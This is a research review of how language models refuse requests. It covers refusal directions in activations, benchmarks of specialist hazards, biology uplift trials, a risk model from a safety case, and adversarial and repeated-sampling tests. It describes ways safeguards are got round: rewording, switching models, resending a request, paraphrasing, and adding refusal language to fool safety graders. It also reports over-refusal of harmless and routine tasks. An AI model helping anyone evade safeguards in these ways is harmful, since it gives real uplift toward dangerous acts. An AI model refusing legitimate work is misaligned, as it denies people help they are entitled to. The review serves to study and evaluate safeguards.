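Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on one direction in the models' internal activations. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless instructions, and suppressing it made them refuse harmful ones less often. If refusal depended on nothing else, models would use the same mechanism to refuse mild and dangerous requests.

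Later studies found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified groups of up to five independent directions that all controlled refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of request that a model might decline or fail to answer, including hate speech, help with crime, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions for these types had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly unrelated. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

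Even so, steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect in all three models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters (learned numbers). The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in how the models worded their refusals. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with extra components for particular topics and styles. The steering results are limited evidence for this, because at the strengths used in the main results, most directions made the models refuse over 90% of all requests. Steering that strong could hide real differences between types of refusal.

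*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made a tighter comparison, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt was unanswerable (for example, a question about an invented person), one was harmful or invaded someone's privacy, and the other two were answerable versions of these. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Components specific to each kind appeared mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues describe this as the model committing to a refusal and then specifying the grounds.

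If refusing to guess and refusing to do harm have this much in common, then refusing to write an insult and refusing to help with a weapon probably do too. This is decent evidence that mild and dangerous requests trigger a shared tendency to refuse, at least in small open models.

### Is recognising harm separate from refusing?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for refusal and the recognition of harm at different points in the prompt. They studied versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, focusing on harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last word of the request, the activations in these cases grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. A few formatting markers later, just before the reply, the activations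 grouped by whether the model would refuse.

The researchers then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, strengthening the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. But their conference slides show that the refusal direction also produced "No" for a request to make a bomb, so it may just favour negative answers. The test therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the model's judgement of harm stays the same.

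An online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that harm directions can vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. If so, the way a model recognizes harm would depend more on the type of risk than the way it refuses does.

Other studies disagree about how separately models represent harm and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two representations in Llama 2. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found similarities no higher than 0.10 in a multilingual model, where harm was detectable in the middle layers and the change that produces a refusal grew in later ones. *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity varied with depth in Llama-3.1-8B and was lowest in the late layers. By contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found the two closely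 aligned wherever it could estimate both, with similarities 76–97% of the highest it treated as achievable.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of prompts. If a model refuses every harmful request in a sample and answers every harmless one, sorting the requests by harm gives the same two groups as sorting them by refusal. The two directions will then look alike even if the model handles harm and refusal separately.

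A model may also represent that something is wrong without this affecting whether it refuses. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the internal representation of morality in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, between 42 pairs of matched requests. The model's moral judgements depended on a broad range of these parts, but its refusals depended on little beyond a single harm signal. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, however, drew on broader moral content, and the results for a Qwen model were inconclusive.

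### How general is the harm signal?

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate detector for each of 55 types of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, from racial hate to weapons. A single shared component accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the detectors in nearly every layer. That suggests the model has a very general signal for harm, but the component may partly reflect differences in how the harmful prompts and everyday instructions were written. Each detector learned from only ten harmful prompts, and all 55 learned to separate them from the same kind of everyday instructions. The detectors' average accuracy fell from 90% to 65% on harmful and harmless prompts from other sources.

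Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used better-matched prompts, such as a request to grow illegal cannabis and one to grow tomatoes. They studied 11 categories of harm in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each category, they removed the part of its harm direction shared by all categories, then strengthened the rest while the model processed harmless requests.

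The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three models much more likely to classify a harmless request as harmful. The remainders for physical harm and illegal activity, the categories that include weapons, had small effects. Offensive content therefore seems to have its own strong harm signal in addition to the general one. A low-stakes test made up of insults may partly measure that extra signal, which would reveal little about how a model responds to requests for weapons.

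Judging a request harmful did not always lead to refusal either. In the Qwen model, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the rate at which the model judged requests harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but it produced refusals only 1.0% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised that rate by 5.1 points and produced refusals 7.1% of the time. Park and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the refusal figures are approximate.

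Park and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the model already refused, and Son and colleagues kept only those that all six of their models refused. Both studies therefore describe what happens after a model has recognised a reason to refuse. They can't show how often models fail to recognise one, which matters a great deal for dangerous requests.

### Harmfulness or alarming words?

A model that appears to recognise harm could just be reacting to words like "kill" or "bomb". Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model by current standards. Kwon varied harmfulness and alarming wording independently, with 120 prompts for each combination, and also used a *probe*, a simple classifier that rates how harmful a request is from 0 to 1, based on the model's activations.

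| Request | Refusal rate | Harm score from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 8% | 0.035 |

The model refused harmful requests at the same rate whether or not they contained alarming words, and their harm scores were almost the same, so it was not just matching keywords. Wording did matter for harmless requests, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the requests with alarming words all came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions written to sound harmful, while the others were everyday instructions from a different source.

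Alarming words also can't raise a refusal rate that is already 100%, so Kwon repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, a gap that could easily be chance with 120 prompts in each group. The model refused only 12% of the harmless requests with alarming words, so harmfulness again mattered much more than wording.

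This is mildly encouraging for low-stakes tests, because it suggests that even small models respond to the purpose of a request. But the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of fairly blatant requests that most readers could recognize as harmful even without the alarming words. The experiment doesn't show how models respond to requests that only a specialist could recognize as harmful.

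### Hazards that only a specialist would notice

A request about a hazardous substance may look like a homework question to someone who doesn't know what the substance does. In the same way, a model can fail to recognize dangerous requests even if it recognizes every mild one.

*SOSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this problem, with 3,000 prompts, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The researchers took hazardous items from official regulations and lists, then added technical names for them from scientific databases. They instructed a language model to write requests that would seem innocent to a general reader but harmful to an expert. Another model rated 72% of the prompts as needing at least some specialist knowledge to understand.

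Jiang and colleagues tested 26 models released up to August 2025. They measured how often each gave a reply that broke the test's safety policy, so lower figures are better:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Pharmacology | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 5.6% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 41.8% | 20.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without reasoning | 15.2% | 26.2% | 35.6% | 23.7% |
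| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 96.4% | 84.9% |

GPT-4.1 gave harmful replies to about half of these prompts, although Jiang and colleagues report that its rate on AdvBench can be as low as zero. Anyone who relied on AdvBench would have badly overestimated the model's safety on technical requests. Different automated graders scored the two tests, but both agreed with human labels about 85% of the time on a sample of replies to the new test, so grading probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

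The choice of prompts may explain more. Jiang and colleagues tested candidate prompts on three small models and favoured those that drew harmful replies, which would raise the failure rate of other models too. Most of the prompts also don't involve mass-casualty harm. Only 4% fall under violence and terrorism, while 26% concern unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, and 15% misinformation.

It is also hard to tell from a harmful reply whether GPT-4.1 failed to recognise the hazard or recognised it and helped anyway. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason before answering cut its rate of harmful replies from 23.7% to 10.6%, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rate fell from 42.7% to 14.1%. Reasoning may help a model recognise a hazard, but it could also make the model more willing to decline. When Jiang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet more room to reason, its rate rose from 12.5% to 16.7%.

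Ignorance of the science doesn't seem to be the main factor. Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the same terms, and concluded that lack of knowledge explained only a small share of safe replies. So models often recognise technical hazards and decline. But this check covered only the safe replies and relied on the models' own reports of their knowledge. A model that gives usable harmful detail plainly has relevant knowledge, but it may not connect that knowledge with the danger of the request.

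### Hazards hidden in the data

In BioSecBench-Refusal, the agent experiment by Wintermute and colleagues, an agent may have to analyse a file before it can recognise a hazard. Specialists concealed hazards in its 46 "red-team" tasks, such as a toxic protein that only an attached file reveals. One routine task, by contrast, names a cobra toxin and asks for molecules that would bind to it, which resembles antivenom research.

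Even the strictest combination of model and software failed to refuse 38% of the red-team tasks. Most refusals came from providers' filters, which often blocked a task before the model could examine the data.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Kwon's finding that harmfulness matters more than wording, because the two experiments tested different things. Kwon gave a small model requests whose purpose was obvious. In the biology tasks, filters reacted to the text of the request, but the hazard lay outside that text.

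Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks this way, compared with 13% when they were just given the tasks. A refusal counted as correct only if its stated reason matched the specialists' assessment. The researchers see the increase as a preliminary sign that reasoning helps agents find hidden hazards.

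The gain may partly reflect greater suspicion, because asking GPT-5.5 to look for danger apparently also made it more likely to treat legitimate work as dangerous. When it had to judge routine tasks, its own refusals of them, not counting the filter's, rose from about 4% to 20%.

Even BioTIER's strictest models did badly on one biology theme, perhaps also because they failed to recognize the questions as dangerous. But the refusal rates would be the same if developers had decided to allow those questions.

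### What this means for low-stakes tests

The evidence for a shared tendency to decline is reasonably good, but it comes from open models with at most about 20 billion parameters. It may not fully apply to the leading models, especially those that reason at length before they answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model that Reblitz-Richardson studied, the written reasoning could change the decision in either direction. If the decision can still change during the reasoning, it could depend much more on the subject of the request.

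If the same tendency to refuse applies to both mild and dangerous requests, a sharp fall in refusals of mild requests after retraining is a useful warning that the model may have become less willing to decline anything. Testers would first have to rule out harmless explanations, such as a new policy that permits crude jokes. A high or stable score is much less informative. Nearly any model can recognise a request for an insult, so the score doesn't show whether the model can recognise a technical hazard, and models may well fail on the most dangerous requests because they don't recognise the hazard.

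Testers can study recognition separately by asking a model whether a request is hazardous, as Zhao et al. and Wintermute et al. both did. The prompts would still need protection, but a yes-or-no answer reveals far less than an answer to the request. A model that can't identify the hazard even when asked is unlikely to refuse for the right reason. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because the question prompts the model to look for a hazard it might otherwise miss.

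## Does refusing a dangerous request prevent harm?

Even a correct refusal of a dangerous request is only a proxy for preventing harm. It prevents harm only if the answer would have helped someone cause it, and only if that person can't get equally good help elsewhere. There is less evidence on whether models' answers are usable than on whether models refuse, less still on whether those answers make people more capable of causing harm, and least on whether harm results.

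### Replies that are neither answers nor refusals

Most refusal tests record only whether a model refused. Weidener and colleagues sorted replies to their protein-design prompts into five levels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. A partially compliant reply addresses the task but hedges and leaves out something substantial. Nine of the 18 frontier models tested refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth of them.

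A yes-or-no score hides large differences in how models handled these prompts. In the table, indirect refusals count as refusals, and rows that add up to less than 100% include some unusable replies.

| Model | Refused | Partly answered | Fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 64.3% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.0% | 3.8% | 93.2% |
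| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 36.2% | 59.1% |

Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full answers equally often, but Grok 4.20's refusal rate was 65 points higher. By refusal rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro is closer to Flash Lite, which answered nearly everything in full. Whether the help it gave was closer to Grok 4.20's or Flash Lite's depends on how useful its partial answers were. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 23% of the help requested if each partial answer was worth a tenth of a full one, and about 68% if each was worth eight-tenths.

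Weidener and colleagues did not measure usefulness, but they found that only 32.4% of the 540 partial answers from the nine models cited a safety concern. Many of the others may have been incomplete for ordinary reasons, such as uncertainty about the science. The prompts also describe legitimate research, for which a cautious partial answer may be right.

Partial answers matter less for ranking models. Counting them as refusals barely changes the order across the whole test (a rank correlation of 0.997). It changes the order more on the dual-use prompts alone, where DeepSeek R1 rises from last of 19 models to eleventh.

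### Grading what a reply contains

Automated graders can misjudge a reply because of how it sounds. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine safety guards, which are models that check other models' replies for harmful content. Some guards changed their verdict to harmless when the researchers added refusal language to a harmful reply without removing the harmful content. The size of the effect varied widely between guards.

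The likely cause is the guards' training data. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful", so a guard could learn to classify any reply containing a refusal as unharmful, regardless of the rest of the reply. Guards trained on more varied safe replies were much less affected, though the guards also differed in other ways.

Refusal researchers mostly use other graders, but a reply that hedges and then helps has the same mix of cautious language and substantive content. BioTIER's judge models checked only for the requested content, which should make this mistake less likely.

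A grader can also mistake a worthless answer for a dangerous one. This could happen in BioTIER because Marshall and colleagues do not yet check answers for accuracy.

Grading replies on a scale would help with both problems. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's reply would be without safeguards). The scale is relative to the model, so a reply scored 1 from a weak model may be less useful than a reply scored 0.3 from a strong one. To judge the danger, an evaluator also needs to know what people can do with the model when it has no safeguards.

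### What counts as uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that existing safety tests stop too early. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, usually ends once the model produces it. Testers rarely find out whether a person could use that output, or what the same person could have done with a search engine.

They propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

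U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without AI and some people can with it, U is infinite, and they recommend treating that as the most serious kind of warning.

Nobody can ethically run this experiment on a real attack, so researchers use safer tasks that resemble parts of one, and these tasks are also surrogates. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that performance on a safe task predicts performance on similar tasks. Their example threshold is an R² of 0.25, which is far below IQWiG's standard for a strong medical surrogate.

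### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether AI helped novices do biology in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

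The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. To meet the main outcome, a participant had to complete three of them: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing an engineered virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring how much the models helped than how well safeguards blocked that help. This is the right thing to measure when judging a refusal, because refusing can prevent at most the harm that the answer would have added.

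Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Too few people finished for the trial to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Given the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

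The secondary results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

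Vaccaro and colleagues warn that "no significant difference" is evidence of safety only if the study rules out the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. Both of the trial's intervals end at 2.62, so it does rule out a fivefold increase, which is fairly reassuring about these novices and these models. It doesn't rule out a doubling, which most people would consider important if the outcome were a mass-casualty attack.

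The trial also shows that a model can answer a request without helping much. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate. If the participants' requests to the models had been dangerous, a typical refusal test would have counted all the faulty replies as safeguard failures.

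### Novices at a keyboard

Studies of written work have found much larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. It also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

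If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% of the AI group had done so. The AI group would then have been 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. With AI, the novices outscored experts on three of the four tests experts had also taken.

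The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. AI showed no benefit in one task, where every participant received the main scientific paper on the method. The AI group scored 53.4% and the others scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues think having the paper removed much of the advantage of AI. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that an answer adds little when people already have a good source.

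Safeguards seem to have made little difference in this study. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% did not mention any difficulty getting past them. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and many of the questions may not have been sensitive enough to trigger a refusal.

### Why the results differ

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the laboratory trial and the Institute's study. As an odds ratio, the laboratory result is about 0.78, with a rough interval from 0.2 to 3.0, which barely overlaps with the Institute's interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

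The two studies measured different steps on the way to harm. Someone with a feasible protocol still needs manual skill to carry it out and practice at judging whether cells look healthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because such skills are easier to learn by watching. People without AI may also have had enough time, with eight weeks of internet access, to find much of the written information themselves.

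Even if AI helps many more people write a feasible protocol, a laboratory trial may be too small to detect the effect on how many succeed. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a feasible protocol from 20% to 54%, and one in ten of those people can carry it out. The success rate then rises from 2% to 5.4%. With 77 people in each group, about two would succeed without AI and four with it, a difference that a trial of this size could not distinguish from chance.

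Whether a refusal prevents harm also depends on the type of help requested. In the laboratory trial, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with assembling DNA, which required them to analyse sequences and choose fragments. Refusing would therefore have withheld useful help with growing cells but mostly mistakes about assembling DNA.

This pattern will probably change as models improve. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors when analysing sequences, and they caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. Their trial also did not cover buying materials or setting up a laboratory, so even a participant who completed every task would have had more to do before they could cause harm.

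### When another model will answer

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a refusal may deter people less than a plausible wrong answer, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, though their study was not designed to compare the two. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts, so a stricter model's refusal rarely prevents a user from getting an answer. Marshall and colleagues call switching models in this way "model shopping" and point out that it takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist.

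The human studies compared people using AI with people using only the internet. Judging one company's refusals also requires a comparison with people using any other model that would answer. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the internet, 2% with the best model that will answer, and 5% if the strongest model, which refuses, answered instead. The refusal then lowers the novice's chance of success by 3 percentage points. If the model that answers later becomes as good as the one that refuses, the refusal will no longer reduce the risk.

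A common reply is that the most capable models matter most, and it has some merit. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 379 substantive answers, but these may have been wrong. A weaker model's answers are presumably wrong more often, and the laboratory trial showed how easily wrong answers can slow a novice down.

Trying several leading models was also less productive. Four closed models that Marshall and colleagues retested in July 2026 together answered only around 60% of the hazardous prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. Adding Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5 raised the number of prompts answered by 9.3%. Someone who wanted one of these four models to answer the other 40% or so would have had to get past its safeguards.

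The leading closed models' advantage over open models may not last long. Using outside data, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, and reports that the gap has narrowed over two years. The estimate is for general ability, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. If it is about the same, refusals by the leading models delay access to a given level of help by less than a year, unless developers of open models find safeguards that users cannot remove.

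### From resistance to risk

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could connect tests of safeguards to an estimate of harm. They give an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level, for a hypothetical company. The company's assistant could give real help to novices planning a large-scale attack, and the company relies on safeguards to prevent this.

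The company first measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get useful answers to them. The company records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after each hour of work, using the 0-to-1 scale to grade the answers.
3. The company adds time for safeguards that it tests separately, such as banning accounts, and extends the results into a smooth curve.

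The curve gives E(r), the total time someone must spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered. The company then estimates the yearly risk as:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

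The company calculates this risk with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. Only p(t) changes. For the protected assistant, the model assumes that people make the same requests as they otherwise would but take longer:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a person makes per day with the unprotected assistant, so r/Q is the number of days r requests take. If 30 days of work with the unprotected assistant gives a 1% chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, reaching the same 1% chance takes 60 days. Safeguards reduce the risk in this model because some people give up before then.

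Some invented figures show how the calculation works. Suppose that evading the safeguards doubles the time everything takes:

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, unprotected | Success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0.25% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 60 days | 20% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 120 days | 10% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.375% | 1.5% | 0.75% |

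With four attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the expected number of deaths a year is 15 with no assistant, 60 with the unprotected assistant and 30 with the protected one. The uplift is therefore 45 deaths a year for the unprotected assistant and 15 for the protected one. The company would then compare the protected assistant's uplift with the limit it had set.

The "no assistant" column depends on which other assistants people can use instead of this company's. If a permissive rival doubled the chances in that column, expected deaths without the company's assistant would rise to 30 a year, the same as with it, and the company's uplift would fall to zero. A company can therefore truthfully report that it adds no risk while the risk to the public remains high.

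The company keeps testing after release, because someone may find and share a method that defeats the safeguards on every request. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the estimated risk took three months to cross the limit after such a method appeared. The company in their example promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month. That would be too slow if an attacker needed only a few days of help.

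### Which inputs are measured

Only one of the model's main inputs comes directly from testing the safeguards:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year, damage per success, time people will spend | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant, requests per day | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
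| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team results, extrapolated, with some judgement about banned accounts |

Experts also have to judge whether the test requests represent what attackers would ask. Human trials like those above could help estimate the two success rates, but the uncertainty would remain large. In Hong and colleagues' interval for completing the core tasks, the upper end is about 11 times the lower end.

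In the invented example, a stronger safeguard that tripled the time instead of doubling it would cut the uplift from 15 deaths a year to 5. If there were 40 attempts a year instead of the four the experts estimated, the uplift with the original safeguard would be 150 deaths a year. The experts' guess about the number of attempts can therefore affect the result more than the red team's measurements.

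Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of them. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, which would be wrong if a helpful assistant encouraged more people to try. It also assumes that people keep using the assistant however long its safeguards delay them. Taken literally, this second assumption can make a heavily protected assistant look safer than no assistant at all, when in practice people would give up on it and use the internet.

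Even so, the risk model shows which facts a claim of safety depends on. The important one is how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's attempt, and the refusal rate is not an input. An AI model could refuse every dangerous request in a test and still add little time if one evasion method, once found, worked on all of them. If finding the method took a day and the developer did not block it, a 30-day attempt would take 31 days, and the risk would be almost the same as with no safeguards.

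## Do test results hold under attack and in real use?

In a typical refusal test, a tester sends a plainly worded request and records the reply. Someone who wants dangerous help can reword a refused request and keep trying, and a model may treat a real user differently from a tester. Public tests also become less informative once developers train on their prompts. These problems affect results for mild and dangerous requests to different degrees.

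### Prompts written to get past refusals

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models with 500 prompts that experienced testers wrote to get past refusals. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crimes such as fraud. For each prompt, the testers wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contained specific harmful help, and a panel of three models answered them. A model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, so lower is better. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which tests for over-refusal.

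Risk scores ranged from 14.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.1 for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused the most harmless prompts (21.8%), while DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.6% of them. But a model can have a low risk score without refusing so many harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, when it could reason first, had a risk score of 19.6 and refused 4.0% of them.

A model that does well on plain requests can still do badly on adversarial attacks. SOSBENCH notes that GPT-4.1's rate of harmful replies to AdvBench's blatant requests can be as low as zero. The same model's risk score on FORTRESS, which uses adversarial requests, was 57.2. The two tests also differ in subject and grading, so the attacks may explain only part of the gap.

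For five open-weight models, Knight and colleagues give risk scores by domain:

| Model | Political violence and terrorism | Crime | Weapons of mass destruction and explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.3 | 22.3 | 23.3 |

Models that resisted attacks in one domain also resisted them in the others. The correlation between the crime and weapons scores is above 0.99, which supports low-stakes tests more strongly than most of the evidence on plain requests does. But this evidence covers only five models, none of the prompts is trivial, and open-weight models usually run without the separate filters that make protection uneven.

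Domains with similar scores may also differ in how hard they are to attack. The testers kept revising each prompt until it worked on some model, so they may have put more work into the harder subjects. When the UK AI Security Institute measured effort instead, its experts took far longer to defeat biological safeguards than other safeguards.

### Asking again

Even someone with no skill at writing such prompts can repeat a request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

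1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model refuses a request 99% of the time and another refuses it 99.9% of the time. A test that sends the request ten times will probably record a refusal rate of 100% for both. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one answer is 95% for the first model and 26% for the second.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is only roughly true. A filter that blocks a piece of text will probably block the same text again. When Jordan resent refused prompts four times, each model gave a mix of refusals and answers to at most 15% of them. A 1% average failure rate could also mean that one request in 100 always works and the others never do, in which case repeating a request achieves nothing. But people learn from failed attempts, which raises p. Providers can limit k by banning accounts.

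In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating a request. They sent each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public refusal test, 10,000 times to five small open models. For comparison, they recorded the single reply each model gives to each request when it always picks the most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single reply | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
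|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models look almost equally safe from a single reply, but they differ by up to 56 points after 10,000.

With this many replies, even a very accurate grader could create false failures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have failed at least once. Only 17.9% did for Olmo, which suggests that the grader wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of its replies. Grading errors therefore probably don't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, unless the grader was much less accurate on that model.

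Small changes in wording can have as large an effect as sending the same request 10,000 times, which few people would do. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests related to biosecurity, so the experiment omits some of the prompts most relevant to dangerous requests.

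Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting an answer to mild and dangerous requests alike, but this matters much more for dangerous ones. Few people would try 300 times to get an insult, and one more insult does little damage. A single full answer to a dangerous request could do great damage, and the person asking may be willing to spend weeks on it. A refusal rate that is good enough for mild requests could therefore be far too low for dangerous ones.

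### Forecasting failures too rare for a test to find

Developers cannot send billions of prompts to a model before releasing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a project led by researchers at Anthropic, tried to forecast rare failures from a few hundred prompts. For each prompt, they measured the probability of a harmful answer instead of waiting for one to appear. If n different prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

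1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

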